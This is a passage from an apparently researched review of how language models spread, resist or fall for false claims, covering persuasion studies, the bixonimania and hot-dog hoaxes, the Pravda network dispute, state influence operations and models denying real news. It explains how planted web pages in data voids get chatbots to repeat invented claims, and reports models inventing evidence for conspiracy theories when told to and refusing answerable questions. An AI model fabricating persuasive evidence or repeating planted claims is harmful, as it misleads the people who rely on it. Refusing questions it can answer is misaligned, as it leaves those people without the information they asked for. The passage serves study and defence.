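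### Propaganda from one or two sentences

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports the test closest to giving a model a short false claim and measuring its effect on people. The test, one of the oldest, started with six articles from covert propaganda campaigns that probably had links to Russia or Iran. For each article, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three new articles on each of the six subjects.

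In December 2021, the researchers surveyed 8,221 Americans. Each person read articles on two of the subjects and gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything. The table shows how many agreed with the propaganda's main point:

| What people read | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
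| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Better-written prompt, most persuasive article on each subject | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles had most of the effect of the real propaganda and took very little human work. But the figure for the most persuasive articles is too optimistic, because the researchers used the survey results to choose them. A propagandist would have to guess which articles would work best, or pay for a survey first.

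Some of the six claims were debatable rather than simply false. The one most like an invented claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, which was false and probably new to most readers. Two of GPT-3's three articles on the wall were significantly less persuasive than the original. This may be because the claim had little supporting material, but three articles on one subject are too few to tell.

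As in tests on models, people who agreed with the claim may have believed it or may only have been reporting what the article said. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they asked only once, right after people read the article.

Other early results also suggest that GPT-3 wrote about as convincingly as people did. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment in which 697 people were slightly worse at recognising false tweets written by GPT-3 (a score of 0.89) than those written by people (0.92). In real use, a Russian-linked site's articles were as persuasive after it adopted AI as before, according to Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) in *Generative propaganda*.

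### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

A conversation lets the model answer a reader's particular doubts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each experiment worked in the same way:

1. A participant described a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 out of 100.
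2. At random, a model received instructions to argue for the theory or against it.
3. The two talked until the participant ended the conversation or had sent ten messages.
4. The participant rated the theory again.

The results in the table come from the paper's first version, which covered three experiments with 2,724 people. All three used GPT-4o. Another model rated the accuracy of GPT-4o's factual claims from 0 to 100.

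| GPT-4o's condition | People | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against | Accuracy, for | Accuracy, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 points | −12.1 points | 70 | 79 |
| Standard model | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 77 | 89 |
| Standard model, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.8 points | −11.2 points | 90 | 91 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at promoting a theory as at debunking it. OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference, because the standard model was just as willing to argue for a conspiracy. The prompt in these experiments explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. One participant began with 49% confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o cited supposedly classified documents and independent laboratory findings, their confidence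 rose to 99%.

The current version of the paper adds an experiment with 1,272 people and four newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. These models averaged about 2,580 words per conversation, twice as many as the standard GPT-4o, so the figures in the table may not predict their effects well.

None of the experiments had a control group that skipped the persuasive conversation. The difference between arguing for and against a theory is therefore more certain than how much each one raised or lowered belief. In the first experiment, the difference was 25.8 points. If thinking about the theory again had by itself raised belief by two points, the model's real effects would have been a rise of 11.7 points and a fall of 14.1. The claim that promoting and debunking work equally well depends on this unmeasured change being small.

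The averages also don't show how far individual people moved. When the model with its safeguards removed argued against a theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 8% when it argued for one. Promotion more often produced smaller shifts, with many people taking a theory somewhat more seriously, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon one.

Participants nevertheless preferred the model that promoted their theory. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and found more of its information new (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). Their trust in AI also rose more. The study's design partly explains this preference, because every participant had chosen a theory they found somewhat believable, and a debunking model had to disagree with them.

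Conspiracy theories are also an imperfect substitute for false claims. The theories participants chose included the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is disputed but not known to be false. The researchers also excluded firm believers and firm sceptics, so the results apply to people whose views could easily shift in either direction.

### Correcting the belief

After the model had argued for a theory, the researchers corrected what it had told people. In the first version's results, the correction lowered belief by 17.7 points for the model without safeguards and by 14.6 points for the standard model. People ended up believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start.

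This is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and had to confirm that they understood. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which could see the whole earlier conversation, including the persuader's instructions, and rebutted the persuader's false claims one by one. People misled by a chatbot would rarely get such a warning, let alone such a well-informed correction.

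The warning may also have caused much of the correction, because people who have just learned that an experiment involved deception know which answer the researchers now expect. A group that received only the warning, or only the second conversation, would have shown how much each contributed. Correcting the false belief immediately was the ethical choice, but it prevented anyone from measuring how long the belief would have lasted.

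### Does it help to require accurate arguments?

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer let the model invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model then raised belief by 4.8 points on average, less than half the 11.9 points in the second experiment, while its ability to debunk barely changed.

Part of the drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory. It often began by supporting the theory, then presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points.

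When the model did argue for the theory, the instruction seems to have helped less than the first version of the paper reports. It gives a "67% relative efficacy reduction" for these cases compared with the second experiment. But the average of 4.83 points combines the 85.4% of conversations in which the model complied with the 14.6% in which it didn't, so the average for the first group should be:

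[4.83 − 0.146 × (−14.4)] / 0.854 ≈ 8.1 points

That is about 68% of the effect in the second experiment, so the percentage in the paper appears to be the share of the effect that remained. The reduction would then be only about a third.

A model can raise belief in a conspiracy theory without lying. It can select suggestive facts, leave out context, or combine true statements to imply a false conclusion. Psychologists call this paltering. A fact-checker would find little to correct in the individual claims from the most accurate quarter of conversations, yet the model still raised belief in those conversations by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments.

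The instruction looks useful, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main results. The first version describes all three experiments as preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans in advance. According to the current version, they didn't register the third one separately, and all its results are exploratory. That experiment also added the new rule and removed the permission to invent evidence at the same time, so it can't show whether removing the permission would have been enough on its own. Even if the instruction works, an operator who wants to mislead people can leave it out.

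### Cheap to write, expensive to check

A false article can cause harm even if few people believe it, because somebody may have to check it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *VEX-Bench* with 5,880 articles by seven models. For half, the models had to invent a false article about a neutral topic, and for the other half, distort a real one. GPT-5.2 rated each article on how many checkable claims it made, how much harm it could do, how credible its sources looked, how much it resembled real journalism, and how much work it would take to verify.

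The researchers combined these ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, into one score:

VEX score = share of valid articles × share not refused × average of the five ratings

For example, simply asking for an invented article gave a score of 0.421 × 0.319 × 0.576, or about 0.08. A model that refuses may also fail to return a valid article, so the score may count some refusals twice. This makes the separate ratings easier to interpret than the score.

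On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check with an AI agent that searched the web. The ratio of checking cost to writing cost ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast, mostly because the writing models differed in price. The cost of checking varied only from about 15 to 22 cents. These estimates exclude human labour. The agent couldn't consult experts or obtain unpublished data, so the articles that were hardest to verify would have cost far more to check.

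Invented articles often attributed statements by imaginary experts to real institutions such as the Federal Reserve, so a reader who checks only that the institution exists would be reassured. Compared with invented articles, distorted ones usually kept more true claims and had sources that looked more credible. Checking a distorted article may require comparing it with the original. Paltering poses a similar problem for fact-checkers.

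The ratings describe how an article looks to someone deciding what to check first. Two people rated 100 of the articles by the same method, and GPT-5.2's ratings agreed with theirs fairly well. But nobody measured whether readers believed the articles, and an article can be very hard to verify without being convincing.

### The missing experiment

No published trial appears to have given a model a short brief on an invented claim and measured whether people believed what the model wrote. Among tests of false claims, the closest is the one by Goldstein and colleagues that used articles about the border wall.

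In another near match, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), models argued against conspiracy theories rather than for them. The theories were about two events that had happened only days earlier, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in the theories fell about seven points more than among people who talked to a model about something else, and about six points more than among people who read a list of the known facts.

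A model can therefore change minds about an event too recent to appear in its training data. But little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts than it does with older theories, and more often urged caution and pointed to what nobody yet knew. Those arguments help a model rebut a new claim, but would do little to help it argue for one.

It's hard to predict how persuasive a model would be about an invented claim. Readers would have no prior knowledge to help them resist it, much like a model with no stored answer. But the model would also have fewer facts to use. Most of what GPT-4o told people in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate, and decades of argument about subjects like the Kennedy assassination provide many suggestive facts. There are no such facts about an invented disease, so a model would have to borrow facts about real diseases or make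 some up.

A trial that could settle the matter would have these steps:

1. Invent several harmless claims, and confirm that neither the model nor the participants know anything about them. Add false claims that are already well known, for comparison.
2. Write briefs of different lengths for each claim, such as one sentence, 150 words and 1,000 words.
3. Give each brief to a model under two conditions. In one, tell it to argue for the claim. In the other, ask an ordinary question and leave the brief among its search results.
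4. Assign people at random to read the model's text, the brief itself or an unrelated text by the same model.
5. Measure belief before the reading, straight afterwards and a week later, then tell everyone which claims were invented.

The group that reads only the brief is important. Goldstein and colleagues compared GPT-3's articles with reading nothing and with full propaganda articles, so they couldn't tell how much people would have believed after seeing just the sentences that GPT-3 received. The model's own contribution is:

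added persuasion = average belief after the model's text − average belief after the brief

If belief in the claim averages 60 out of 100 after people read the brief and 68 after they read the model's text, the model has added eight points. If both averages are 60, the model's text was no more persuasive than the brief.

The ordinary question is just as important, because it tests whether people believe a false claim the model has picked up when the model hasn't been told to persuade them. The answer might be less forceful than a deliberate argument, but readers would also have less reason to be suspicious. The researchers could compare answers that name the source with answers that don't, to see whether naming it makes readers less likely to believe the claim.

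The trial wouldn't have to be unusually large. The results from the Kirk study imply that ratings of this kind have a standard deviation of about 26 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points, a common rule gives:

people per group ≈ 16 × (26 / 5)² ≈ 430

Three reading groups would then need about 1,300 people to test one length of brief and one kind of request. Testing every combination of length and request would take several times as many, but each person could read about more than one claim, as respondents did in Goldstein and colleagues' survey.

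## How have hoaxers and propagandists exploited this?

In two well-documented hoaxes, chatbots picked up an invented claim from the web and repeated it to people who asked, although nobody had told them to argue for it. Neither hoax took much work. Propagandists may have tried this on a far larger scale, but researchers disagree about how well it has worked. Propagandists have also used chatbots to help write their fakes.

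### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team began publishing material about bixonimania, an eye condition they had made up. It supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after too much screen time. The team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review, according to Smithsonian magazine, which drew on a report in *Nature*.

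The papers contained plenty of hints that they were fake. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser". The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, including its 50 participants. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the listed funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

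In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini blamed it on blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of the questions named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström gave symptoms alone, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light. Neither account names a chatbot that rejected the disease or gives a rate, so we can tell from the hoax that these systems could repeat the claim, but not how often they did.

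Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how web text ends up in training data, and she points to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. The timing fits retrieval better than training, because developers normally stop collecting training text months before they release a model, and these chatbots repeated the claim within a few months of the first posts. She also mentions that chatbots now take in live information from the web.

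Later answers are harder to explain because, although ChatGPT might still have suggested the disease in 2025, newer models could have trained on the posts by then. To tell whether an answer came from training or from a web search, someone would have had to ask the same questions with web search switched off. It's too late to run that test cleanly, because a current model could have learned about the hoax from the disease's Wikipedia page or the extensive press coverage.

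People also spread the claim. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India cited the preprints as real sources in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted it. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, since a peer-reviewed article looks like a better source than a blog, but she doesn't describe comparing chatbots' answers from before and after the citation.

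### An invented hot-dog championship

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, wrote a page for his own website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first. The page took him 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), which summarises his BBC article of that February. He cited as evidence the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which never took place. Some of the other journalists in the ranking were real reporters who had agreed to appear, and he made up the rest.

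Within a day, Gemini, ChatGPT and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Germain also wrote a page about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searches for the topic mid-interview, and the AI Overview describes an invented Miami officer who directs traffic while keeping three hoops spinning.

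The models almost certainly picked up the hot-dog claim through retrieval, because no developer collects a page, trains a model on it and releases that model within 24 hours. It's much less clear why Claude didn't repeat the claim. It may have retrieved the page and identified it as a joke, or its search may never have returned the page. Only the first would be resistance to a false claim, and an outsider who sees just the final answer often can't tell which happened.

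Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with her own page about a later contest, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. Germain guesses that more pages contained his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to say it was false. If he's right, a debunking can help keep a hoax going, at least when the system gives more weight to the number of mentions than to their content.

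### Why an empty topic is easy to capture

Before the hoax, practically nobody had searched for the best hot-dog eater in technology journalism. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's figures show a flat line for interest in the topic, which makes the topic easy to dominate. Researchers call a topic with little good coverage a "data void". *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) explains that the idea comes from research on search engines but also applies to chatbots that search the web.

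A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a search tool picked pages at random from all those on a topic:

chance of picking a false page = false pages / (false pages + genuine pages)

If a search engine picked one page on a topic at random, a single false page would have a 1% chance of being chosen among 99 genuine pages, and a 100% chance if there were no genuine pages. Real search engines favour sites with a good reputation, which makes a false page even less likely to be chosen on a well-covered topic. This doesn't help when no reputable site has written about the topic.

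When a topic has no other coverage (a data void), the model also loses its other protections. It has no stored answer about a contest that somebody has just invented, and it finds no second page that contradicts the hoax. A data void makes the hoaxer's job much easier but isn't necessary, since 13 planted words were sometimes enough among many genuine search results.

A careful reader could treat the lack of other pages as evidence against the claim, because an international championship is normally mentioned somewhere besides the winner's personal website. A model could apply the same reasoning, but it would need to take into account how many independent sources it had found and who wrote them, without dismissing genuine news that only one outlet has reported so far.

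### How often do chatbots repeat false claims?

The hoaxes are examples that worked, so they are weak evidence of the usual risk. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. In its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

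The headline leaves out an improvement. In 2024, the chatbots often refused to answer, and NewsGuard gives a combined rate of 49% for repeating a claim or declining to debunk it. In 2025, they always answered. The remaining responses are the ones that debunked the claim:

| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
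| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |

So the chatbots both misled and corrected people more often in 2025. NewsGuard reasonably treats a false answer as worse than a refusal, but a user who wanted to know whether a story was true was more likely to find out.

Refusals matter even more in a newer NewsGuard comparison. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 24% of the time, compared with 53% for seven Chinese ones. It attributes the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots' frequent refusal to answer questions on topics that Beijing considers sensitive. The 53% is therefore not an adoption rate, and neither figure can be compared directly with the 35%, which counts only false answers.

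The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fakes and false claims circulating online, including some about wars and AI-generated images. It reports that several models gave false information, both before and after it had written about the claims. One accurate web page may therefore not be enough to fill a data void, perhaps because the chatbot doesn't find the page or doesn't search at all.

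Chatbots did better on established public questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. For some of the more sensitive questions, no model repeated the central false claim. Most errors were of other kinds, such as giving an old figure as current or applying one UK nation's rules to all four. This fits the idea that the risk is greatest on subjects with little coverage, although the two projects used different questions and weren't designed to test it.

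### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories. It launched in April 2022 and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to figures in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard argued in March 2025 that the network exists mainly to influence chatbots rather than human readers. It had tested ten chatbots, which repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. This tactic, which researchers call "LLM grooming," is to publish false text in the hope that developers will train on it or that chatbots will find it when they search.

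Alyukov and colleagues doubted both the figure and the explanation. NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, they write, and had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. On 22 April 2025, they ran their own audit with 13 prompts based on claims that the network had spread. They entered each prompt four times in each of four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2), in both Manchester and Bern:

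13 prompts × 4 chatbots × 4 repetitions × 2 cities = 416 responses

Only 21 responses (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four responses did both, using a Pravda link to support the claim. Of the other 30 that cited a Pravda site, about two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation, and a third presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports".

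The researchers' main argument concerns which prompts led to the citations. Since each prompt produced 32 responses, their counts work out as follows:

| Kind of prompt | Responses | Cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Specific claims from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

They argue that successful grooming should have made Pravda links turn up for all kinds of prompts, but the links appeared only when a question was so narrow that little else on the web addressed it. They conclude that the chatbots cited the network because better sources were missing.

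The audit is good evidence that Pravda sites rarely get into answers on well-covered subjects. It's weaker evidence against grooming, because someone who wanted to influence chatbots would sensibly aim at narrow subjects that nobody else is writing about. Ridl, a website that publishes analysis of Russia, similarly argues that the audit doesn't contradict NewsGuard's broader finding. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose. The two explanations are compatible, because grooming concerns what the network's owners intend and data voids concern when their pages get into answers.

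Links also can't show whether a model learned a false claim in training, since it could repeat the claim without citing anything. In the audit, 17 of the 21 responses that supported a false claim didn't use a Pravda link to support it. By the published rates, Gemini gave 14 of the 21, yet nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. The links therefore don't explain most of the false answers, which may have come from training, from other websites with the same story, or from the prompts, which were based on the false claims.

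The audit is also closer to 52 separate tests (13 prompts on four chatbots) than to 416. Repeating prompts added little information because three of the chatbots gave the same verdict about 96% of the time. The researchers call the audit preliminary and used only English prompts.

Other tests found higher rates. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined how often chatbots refer to Russian state media. Odessa Journal reports that the researchers asked 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages, and that about 18% of answers referred to Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources. The share was slightly over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for openly manipulative ones. These figures cover many more outlets than the Pravda network, and they include references whether or not the chatbot agreed with the source. But they suggest that an audit in English with neutral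 wording would miss part of the problem.

A fabricated story about Moldova shows how the network can help spread a claim it didn't invent. A fake news report, made to look like it came from the Romanian outlet Digi24, used AI-generated audio to make it seem that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Euronews (2025) reports that six chatbots repeated this as fact, and several of them linked to Pravda sites. Claude was one of the six, so a chatbot that avoids one hoax can still repeat another. Lawfare, a national security publication, distinguishes deliberate grooming from stories that spread through so many fringe sites that they eventually appear in search results. Propaganda written only for people can also reach chatbots through those results.

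Some of these gaps seem to close. In an informal check in November 2025, described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot were given two of NewsGuard's prompts, including one about Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Donald Trump. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers, who had written about the claims by then.

On current evidence, models sometimes use Pravda pages in their answers when a web search finds little else. Nobody has shown that the network has changed what models learn in training. Researchers could test this by asking about the network's claims with search switched off, and comparing models whose training data ends before the claims appeared with models whose data ends after.

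### When the propagandist is the user

If propagandists can ask a model to help, they don't need to deceive it. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had disrupted a Russian campaign it calls "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it calls "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), they recruited people in the region, who apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. This original research made up much of what the centre published. The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of it seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

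Antoniuk describes the operators using ChatGPT to forge documents that looked like leaks and to script audio recordings. Some of this material appeared online, and some of the false claims spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them using its models to create campaign material.

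OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how much influence an operation probably has on audiences. This is the highest rating OpenAI has given to a campaign it disrupted. The Record noted that no operation in an earlier OpenAI report scored above 2. The new rating applies to the whole operation, including its staff and front organisation, so it doesn't measure what ChatGPT contributed.

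The operators had reason to exaggerate their success when they told their superior that news outlets had picked up their stories. Alyukov and colleagues mention that Kremlin campaigns often inflate their influence to justify their budgets. The fact-checks and denials are better evidence because they came from outside the operation.

The Iranian operators pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names, published or republished by about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One of the outlets had almost two million followers on Facebook. The operators used ChatGPT to help improve the articles and write the pitches to editors. They also used it to produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

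That contrast suggests the audience came from the outlets rather than the writing. An earlier Russian campaign fits this pattern. Its operators built a front called the International Burke Institute, with copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia, but OpenAI believes it reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI says the 2026 campaigns resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

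### What models add to misuse

Models reduce the work of producing false text, but it never took much. Germain's page took 20 minutes, and Osmanovic Thunström needed two blog posts and two papers. Models probably save more work for a team that has to write in a foreign language, pitch to editors and report to a superior. Huang and colleagues' estimate of under two cents per article shows how far the cost of producing many articles has fallen, and having many articles helps to fill data voids.

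A false claim also seems more neutral when a chatbot repeats it. Visitors to Germain's website can see that the man calling himself champion wrote the page. In a chatbot's answer, the same claim appears in a company's product, with only a link to the source or no source at all. Germain says that visits from Google to other websites have dropped by up to 70% for certain kinds of searches since AI Overviews appeared, because many people stop at the summary. If so, fewer readers now follow a link and see who made the claim.

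Businesses have an obvious reason to exploit this. Germain cites research that found about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. He also found a chatbot relying on a fake study of a medical product, and others repeating sponsored content about finance. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

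Distribution is the main limit. A false page affects a chatbot's users only if somebody asks the right question:

people misled = people who ask × chance the answer repeats the claim × chance a reader believes it

Suppose a fifth of readers believe whatever the chatbot tells them. If 50 people ask about a topic with little written about it and the chatbot repeats the false claim 90% of the time, it misleads nine people. If a million ask about a well-covered topic and it repeats the claim only 1% of the time, it misleads 2,000. The easiest topics to plant false claims about are usually ones hardly anyone asks about, so a hot-dog championship was a safe subject for a hoax.

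A propagandist can get around this by prompting the question as well as supplying the answer. A fake leaked document that spreads on social media gives people a reason to ask a chatbot whether it's real while few reliable pages discuss it. Many people also ask about breaking news, local businesses and specialised products, for which good sources may not exist yet or may be hard to find. Germain names these as subjects where people shouldn't rely on an AI answer. In these cases, a false page's influence depends on how quickly someone publishes a correction and whether the chatbot finds it.

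## Can models resist false text and still accept true news?

A model can reject more false claims by accepting less of what it reads, but it then rejects more true claims too. The problem is worst with news, because a model has no stored record of recent events, real or invented. True news can also contradict what a model has stored, as when a country elects a new president or a drug's recommended dose changes, so a model that relies on stored knowledge to resist false claims will also resist true updates.

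### A worked example

Suppose a model reads 100 new claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. The table compares a model that accepts all of them with one that rejects a quarter of the true claims and 18 of the 20 false ones:

| | Accepts everything | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| True claims rejected | 0 | 20 |
| False claims accepted | 20 | 2 |
| Total errors | 20 | 22 |
| Share of accepted claims that are true | 80% | 97% |

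In a test with only the false claims, the suspicious model would make 90% fewer errors. Over all 100 claims, it makes slightly more. Which model is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does:

total cost = true claims rejected + k × false claims accepted

Here k is how many times worse it is to accept a false claim than to reject a true one. The suspicious model does less harm overall if k is above about 1.1. But if only 5 of the 100 claims are false, k has to be above 5.3, and if only one is false, above 27. A level of suspicion that suits an anonymous forum could therefore do more harm than good with a reliable news service.

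### True and invented news can look alike

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured both kinds of error on recent news. They had a model write realistic reports of invented events, each relevant to a forecasting question such as whether a share price would rise. They then showed four other models 975 passages, one at a time, and asked whether each was fabricated. The last column applies their results to the example above:

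| Model | Invented articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Errors per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% | 33 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% | 54 |

Three of the models caught every invented article, but they would make more errors than a model that accepted every article. Only GLM-5.3 Flash would make fewer, though it missed some of the invented articles.

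The models could still pick out the fabricated passage 94% of the time when the researchers told them that exactly one of five was fabricated. They seem fairly good at ranking passages by how suspicious they are, but bad at deciding how suspicious a passage must be to reject it when they don't know how many are false.

The models showed hardly any of this suspicion when forecasting. The researchers placed the invented article in the context of systems that search once and then forecast. Of the stock forecasts that had originally pointed the other way, 82% switched to match the article, while rerunning the forecast without it reversed 17%. In one of these systems, only 6% of the written explanations included any doubt about the invented event.

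Zhang and Stadie also found that a genuine article in the same position changed 22% of decisions, compared with 64% for an invented one. The invented articles were written for the question, while the genuine ones merely came from the same period. A forecaster should give more weight to an article that bears directly on the question, so this difference doesn't show that models favor invented news over true news.

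### When chatbots deny real events

On 3 January 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, WIRED asked four chatbots why it had happened, using the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and suggested the user had probably seen misinformation. Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

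WIRED's question presupposed a true event, but ChatGPT rejected the premise, as it should when someone asks when the Eiffel Tower moved to Berlin. A president can lose power overnight, so a model's stored knowledge is a weak reason to doubt that one has, though it is a good reason to doubt that a tower has moved.

Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) concludes that ChatGPT got the first answer wrong because it didn't search, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Searching takes time and computing power, so assistants don't do it for every question. Perplexity explained its own error differently, telling WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and may have spent less computation on it. If so, a safeguard against bad requests contributed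 to Perplexity's denial of a true event.

Gemini 3 had a similar problem in November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested the model just before its release, it would not accept that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model initially had no internet connection and accused Karpathy of trickery. It accepted the date once it had access to current information.

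But search doesn't always remove the suspicion. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from February 2026, quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3.0 Pro takes real search results for satire, a simulation or a test. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the model editing a nonfiction newsletter while reasoning that it must treat recent events as fictional. These are individual users' examples, so they don't show how often this happens. According to the first post, the final answers were nearly always reasonable.

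These examples look like role-playing, which researchers also suspect when a model goes along with a false claim. A model can answer correctly about true news while treating it as fiction, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model has accepted the news.

### Using news from the 2030s

A model may accept a new event without working out what follows from it. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with generated events set between 2030 and 2035, including typhoons, elections and a World Cup. People checked the events for consistency, for example that a typhoon's wind speed matched its severity.

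The researchers inserted 542 of these facts and tested three small open models. With facts in the prompt, the models answered about 91% of questions correctly when a single fact gave the answer, but only 33% when they had to work out a consequence, such as an event's effect on the economy. They declined to answer 44% of the consequence questions, which made up about two thirds of their failures. Some of this caution is reasonable, since the facts didn't state the consequences.

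When Llama-3.1-8B relied on several retrieval methods for facts, it answered only 17% of questions correctly and declined 73%. This result is harder to interpret because the paper first describes it as excessive caution when the relevant facts were present, but later reports that these methods often failed to retrieve them. Declining was the right response if the facts never reached the model.

How developers train a model probably affects this caution. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about events after their training data ended, and refusal rates ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Refusing is appropriate when a model has no information, but a model that has learned to refuse nearly all these questions may still tend to refuse after someone supplies the news.

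Zheng, Shao and colleagues also trained models on generated news reports and on pairs of better and worse answers. Gemma's overall accuracy was 79% after this training, compared with 54% when it had the facts only in its prompt. On questions that nobody could answer, OLMo declined less often than before (66% instead of 77%), while Llama and Gemma declined more often.

The main test contains only events that the model should accept, so a model with a perfect score could be good at using news or could accept every claim it is given. A model would need the same skills to use the report of an invented typhoon in 2032 if that report were a hoax.

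### Documents that models change

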